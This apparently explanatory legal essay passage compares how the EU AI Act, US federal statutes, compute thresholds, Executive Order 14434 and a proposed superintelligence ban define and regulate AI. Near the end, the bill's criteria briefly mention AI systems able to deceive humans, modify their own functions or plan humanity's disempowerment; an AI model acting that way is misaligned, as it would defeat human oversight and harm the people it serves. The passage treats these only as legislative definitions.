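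A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo outside assessment, as some medical devices do. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services (which includes credit scoring).

A provider can claim that its system poses no significant risk even if Annex III lists the use. It must then document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities if they ask. New York's hiring law has no such procedure. The bank could not claim the EU exemption, because the Act rules it out for systems that profile individuals.

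O'Shaughnessy predicted that this design would work if officials could easily update the lists. Annex III is fairly easy to update. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers in the statute. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as those already listed. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the list.

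The eight areas limit what the Commission can add. It could probably add software that screens tenants, since housing is close to an essential service. It would have a hard time adding software that sets supermarket prices for individual shoppers, and might need Parliament and the Council to pass a new law. Changing the list of banned practices always requires a new law. After apps that produce fake nude images of real people spread, the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems made for that purpose or lacking reasonable safeguards against it. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and both bans took effect on 2 December. This was quick for EU legislation, but it still required a proposal from the Commission and votes by Parliament and the Council.

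O'Shaughnessy's condition is therefore only partly met. His prediction also leaves out a limit on list updates, which can bring in a use that nobody thought of but can't bring in a system that fails the definition. If the Court of Justice held that logistic regression was not AI, the loan model would have no high-risk duties, however clearly Annex III described credit scoring. The Commission can't fix this by delegated act. The 2021 draft would have let it amend the technique list that way, as Renda and Engler noted with approval, but the final Act has no such list. The Commission can revise its guidelines, but a court is free to disagree with them.

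### What the 2026 law changed

The two bans were part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law meant to make the AI Act simpler to apply. It did not change Article 3(1), as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, nor did it change Annex III or the power to amend that annex. But it did change which systems are subject to duties and when those duties apply.

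Part of the change narrows the term "safety component". The old definition covered a component that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not explain what a safety function was. The new one requires that the component be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control where safety is not involved. Software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger is still a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times by predicting where passengers will call the lift is not. However, a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its intended purpose.

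Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation by August 2028. The law also softened the training duty in Article 4, so companies must take measures to support the development of AI knowledge among their staff but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

The delay affects far more systems. The duties for uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

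The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use by the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that starts using its loan model in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged would not have to follow the high-risk rules, even if the Court of Justice later confirmed that the model was AI. Banks recalculate their models' weights as new repayment records come in, and the law does not specify whether that alone would count as a significant change in design.

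## United States law: borrowed wording, computing power and a change of name

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. Congress has defined AI in separate laws, and later drafters have mostly copied one of two definitions. O'Shaughnessy says little about American statutes in his essay, but they are a good test of his advice because one of these definitions is partly human-based and the other is capability-based.

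### Two federal definitions

The older definition is in section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for 2019, which became law in August 2018. It lists five things that the term artificial intelligence "includes".

| Part | What it covers | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems that perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from data | Capability |
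| 2 | Systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication and so on | Human comparison |
| 3 | Systems designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks | Human comparison, with techniques as examples |
| 4 | Techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task | Technique, with a human comparison |
| 5 | Systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots that pursue goals | Capability |

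A system has to fit only one of the five parts, and because the verb is "includes" and not "means", a court could even add a sixth. The definition is so broad that, on a literal reading, a thermostat meets part 1, since it keeps a room at 20 degrees in unpredictable weather with nobody watching it. Congress wrote the definition for the Pentagon's own AI work, where its breadth did no harm. President Trump's December 2020 order on AI in government and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 then reused it.

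The newer definition, from January 2021, is in section 9401(3) of Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code. It follows the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly. AI "means" a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A second sentence adds that AI systems use inputs to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate "options for information or action".

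The bank's logistic regression fits that second sentence fairly well because a computer built the model from past borrowers' records, although "perceive" is an odd word for reading a loan file. The same formula would probably not fit if a manager had chosen the weights by hand, because no automated analysis would have produced it. Section 9401(3) therefore draws roughly the line that the EU drew three years later with its exclusion for human-defined rules. But a court could read the sentence as only describing how AI usually works, in which case the hand-weighted formula might qualify.

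### The missing word "content"

Section 9401(3) has the same gap that O'Shaughnessy noticed in the OECD's list of outputs. As of August 2026, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* still listed only predictions, recommendations and decisions.

A lawyer who wanted to exclude a chatbot would argue that nobody calls a poem a prediction, and that the EU and the OECD would not have added "content" if the older words had already covered it. One good reply is that a language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is and picking one, so its text is a chain of predictions. Another is that the statute also refers to options for "information", which describes a chatbot's answer reasonably well. The second reply seems better, because it doesn't depend on how engineers build the system.

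President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on AI safety borrowed section 9401(3) and separately defined generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content such as images, video, audio and text. This new definition would have covered nothing if the borrowed one had excluded generative systems, because the order defined generative AI as a class of "AI models", and an AI model as something that implements AI technology. The drafters evidently assumed that generative systems were already AI and wanted a name for them so that they could give agencies particular tasks, such as studying how to label synthetic content. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

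No reported court decision appears to have depended on the missing word, and no agency is known to have exempted a generative system because of it. This is weak evidence that the wording is sound, because hardly anyone has had a reason to test it. The chapter that contains section 9401(3) sets up research institutes, an advisory committee and a coordinating office, so a company gains nothing by proving that its chatbot falls outside its scope.

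When legislators did want to restrict generated content, they avoided the problem. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, covers fakes made with "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means", so a defendant can't escape liability by arguing about what AI is. California's general definition of AI, from 2024, refers to "outputs" without listing any kinds.

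The 2018 definition never had this gap. A chatbot performs a task that requires human-like communication and runs on a neural network, so it meets parts 2 and 3, and no one has to argue that it makes predictions. This supports O'Shaughnessy's claim that human-based wording adapts better to new technology. But the 2018 wording may also cover thermostats, and California made capability-based wording just as durable by making it more general.

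### Compute thresholds

O'Shaughnessy's essay does not discuss compute thresholds, which apply a law to a model if its training takes more than a set number of calculations. These thresholds have since become common in rules for the largest models. They limit a law to complex systems without describing what makes a system complex.

Developers can estimate the number before they start. For a typical language model it is about

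operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. (Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.) GPT-3, O'Shaughnessy's example of extreme complexity, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

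| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | The model is presumptively general-purpose, and its provider has documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the provider must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks |
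| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | The model is a "frontier model"; its developer has transparency duties, which are heavier if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |

GPT-3 passes the first threshold but falls far short of the others. Llama 3.1 is nearly four times over the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but well under California's. The two governments disagree about how much risk to regulate, but they could at least state that disagreement precisely.

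A compute threshold makes it much more certain what the law covers. A spreadsheet is clearly excluded, and the bank's lawyer and the regulator would agree at once that the loan model is too. The threshold does very well on two of Schuett's five requirements, precision and practicability. Some uncertainty remains about what to count, because SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as the original training run. Outsiders also mostly have to trust the developer's figures.

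A fixed computing threshold does badly on permanence, because engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Suppose that a model needed exactly 10^26 operations in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. At that rate, a developer could match it with 1.25 × 10^25 operations in January 2028, an eighth of California's threshold, and with about 6 × 10^24 by September 2028, which is below the EU's threshold too. SB 53 would then be under-inclusive, because it would cover the first model but not later ones that are equally capable. The same threshold can also become over-inclusive over that period, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above it,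 including some that are no longer near the frontier.

Biden's order shows one way to reduce this problem. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its size ("at least tens of billions of parameters"), broad training data, wide applicability and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, such as helping non-experts to design biological weapons. This definition is close to Schuett's advice to combine several properties, but it is much harder to apply because someone has to test the model for dangerous skills. For its reporting duty, the order used a threshold of 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department set technical conditions.

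The EU and California differ most in who can change the computing threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. Providers can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. By O'Shaughnessy's reasoning about agencies, California has given the department too little power over the detail most likely to go out of date.

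Compute thresholds would not help against the harms that worried O'Shaughnessy most, because systems such as the UK exam model and New York's hiring tools use far fewer than 10^23 operations. A discrimination law with such a threshold would exempt nearly every system it was meant to cover. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A high threshold there is consistent with his advice, which made an exception for harms that only specific complex algorithms produce.

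### Agencies after Loper Bright

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024 made it harder to carry out O'Shaughnessy's plan for agencies to make broad statutes precise.

The case arose after a federal fisheries agency ordered owners of herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, at up to about $710 a day, although the statute did not clearly specify who should pay. Under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, requires judges to decide questions of law themselves. Judges may still be persuaded by the agency's view, but they can't defer to it just because the statute is ambiguous.

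Suppose Congress required audits of any system that performs "tasks that normally require human intelligence", and an agency ruled that this covers logistic regression. Before 2024, a bank that sued would have had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable, which is difficult with wording so vague. Now the judge would decide which reading is best, and might agree with the agency or might decide that a task computers have done for decades no longer normally requires human intelligence. Human-based wording was supposed to give the agency discretion, but the courts now hold much of it. Vaguer wording therefore makes the agency's rule less reliable, at least until an appeal court rules on it.

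This difficulty has already arisen over the word "artificial". In February 2024, after voters in New Hampshire received calls with a fake Joe Biden voice, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. The ruling applied an old statute to a new technology without an amendment, as O'Shaughnessy hoped agencies would. But in June 2025, in a case about whether online fax services count as fax machines under the same law, the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the Commission's interpretations. The Commission's reading of "artificial" is probably right anyway, since a cloned voice is artificial in any ordinary sense, but courts could more easily reject a less obvious reading.

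Congress can still give agencies the power to define terms if it does so expressly. The *Loper Bright* opinion cites a labour law that exempts certain companions of elderly people from minimum-wage rules and leaves the terms to be "defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Under a clause like that, the agency chooses the definition, and the court checks that the agency stayed within the power Congress gave it and reasoned properly. An AI statute could let a department define "AI system" by regulation, while naming the harms the department must consider and requiring a review every two years.

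Even with such a clause, Congress must give the agency an intelligible principle to follow, and under the "major questions" doctrine courts want clear authorisation before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic importance. A statute that let one department decide what AI is across the whole economy would invite a challenge on both grounds. Express delegation also raises the objection made to Canada's bill, that legislators vote before they know whom the law will cover. O'Shaughnessy's design still works after *Loper Bright*, but only if Congress writes the delegation into the text rather than leaving a term vague and expecting the agency to settle its meaning.

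The ruling has less effect in two settings. State courts need not follow it when they interpret state law, so it does not determine how much weight they should give New York's rules on hiring software. It also seldom matters when the government regulates itself. In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to manage their own AI, using the broad 2018 definition. It added that this definition excluded systems that follow only human-defined rules, included generative AI, and did not exclude any system for being too simple. The guidance applied O'Shaughnessy's method and adopted his view on classical algorithms, but it imposed no duty on companies that they could contest.

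### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026 President Trump changed the government's word for AI without changing the definition. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

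The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that section 9401(3) gives artificial intelligence. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), concludes that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. On the reading above, a federal lender that scores applicants by logistic regression would therefore be using Super Intelligence.

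The technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" differently, for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, a Newsweek report of 6 December, Giella (2026) found that officials had mostly complied but that both terms remained in use. On one page, the State Department calls Pax Silica, a programme on AI supply chains, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

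This confusion is mostly harmless as long as the order gives both names the same definition. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Dickey sees the practical problem as managing two sets of terms that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. For example, a supplier might read "SI" in a federal tender and "AI" in the contract and the state law that apply to the same product.

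The order's other instruction could matter more. It gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, until 28 November, 60 days, to submit proposed legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a website by Inside the Suits that tracks the order, still listed the proposal as pending on 8 November. Giella's report, from eight days after the deadline, gives only the old definition. No proposal appears to have become public, though Kratsios may have delivered one privately, since it goes to the President first.

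If Congress replaced the definition with one that matched the new name, federal law could narrow to cover only the most advanced systems. That would reverse the broad default O'Shaughnessy recommends. A new definition could also repeat the old wording, perhaps with "content" added, and change very little.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that uses nearly the same word for something they want to ban. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who violate or circumvent its bans and pauses, and a "corporate death penalty" on companies. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

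Their definition of "Artificial Superintelligence" has two alternative parts. The first is human-based and covers an AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide range of fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

The word "match" makes the first part wider than the bill's title suggests. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that superintelligence generally means AI beyond "artificial general intelligence", which would equal human reasoning. The bill would ban both. The summary also doesn't specify whether a system must match an average person or an expert, or in how many fields. It is therefore unclear whether developers could go to prison for a model that beats most people at law, medicine and programming but can't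 reliably run a small shop.

The bill has part of the structure O'Shaughnessy recommended, because its new agency would monitor systems and write rules. But if the ban took effect before those rules defined "match", developers would have to guess what it meant. The constitutional doctrine against vague laws is strictest where the penalty is criminal. The bill would meet much of this objection if it expressly allowed the agency to define "match" by measurable tests and barred prosecution for conduct before the tests were published.

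The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. These criteria are based on capabilities and are easier to test for, but the drafters would have to say what kind of deception they mean, because "deceive humans" could include a poker program that bluffs.

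Because the bill defines its own term, Trump's order could not make a federal lender's regression a crime. The two uses would conflict if Congress enacted a new general definition of Super Intelligence and a later statute used the term without defining it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted that Congress will not adopt the President's usage. Giella quotes Lieu's promise that from 2027 Congress will reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that has reached, or is close to, "the high bar of super intelligence".
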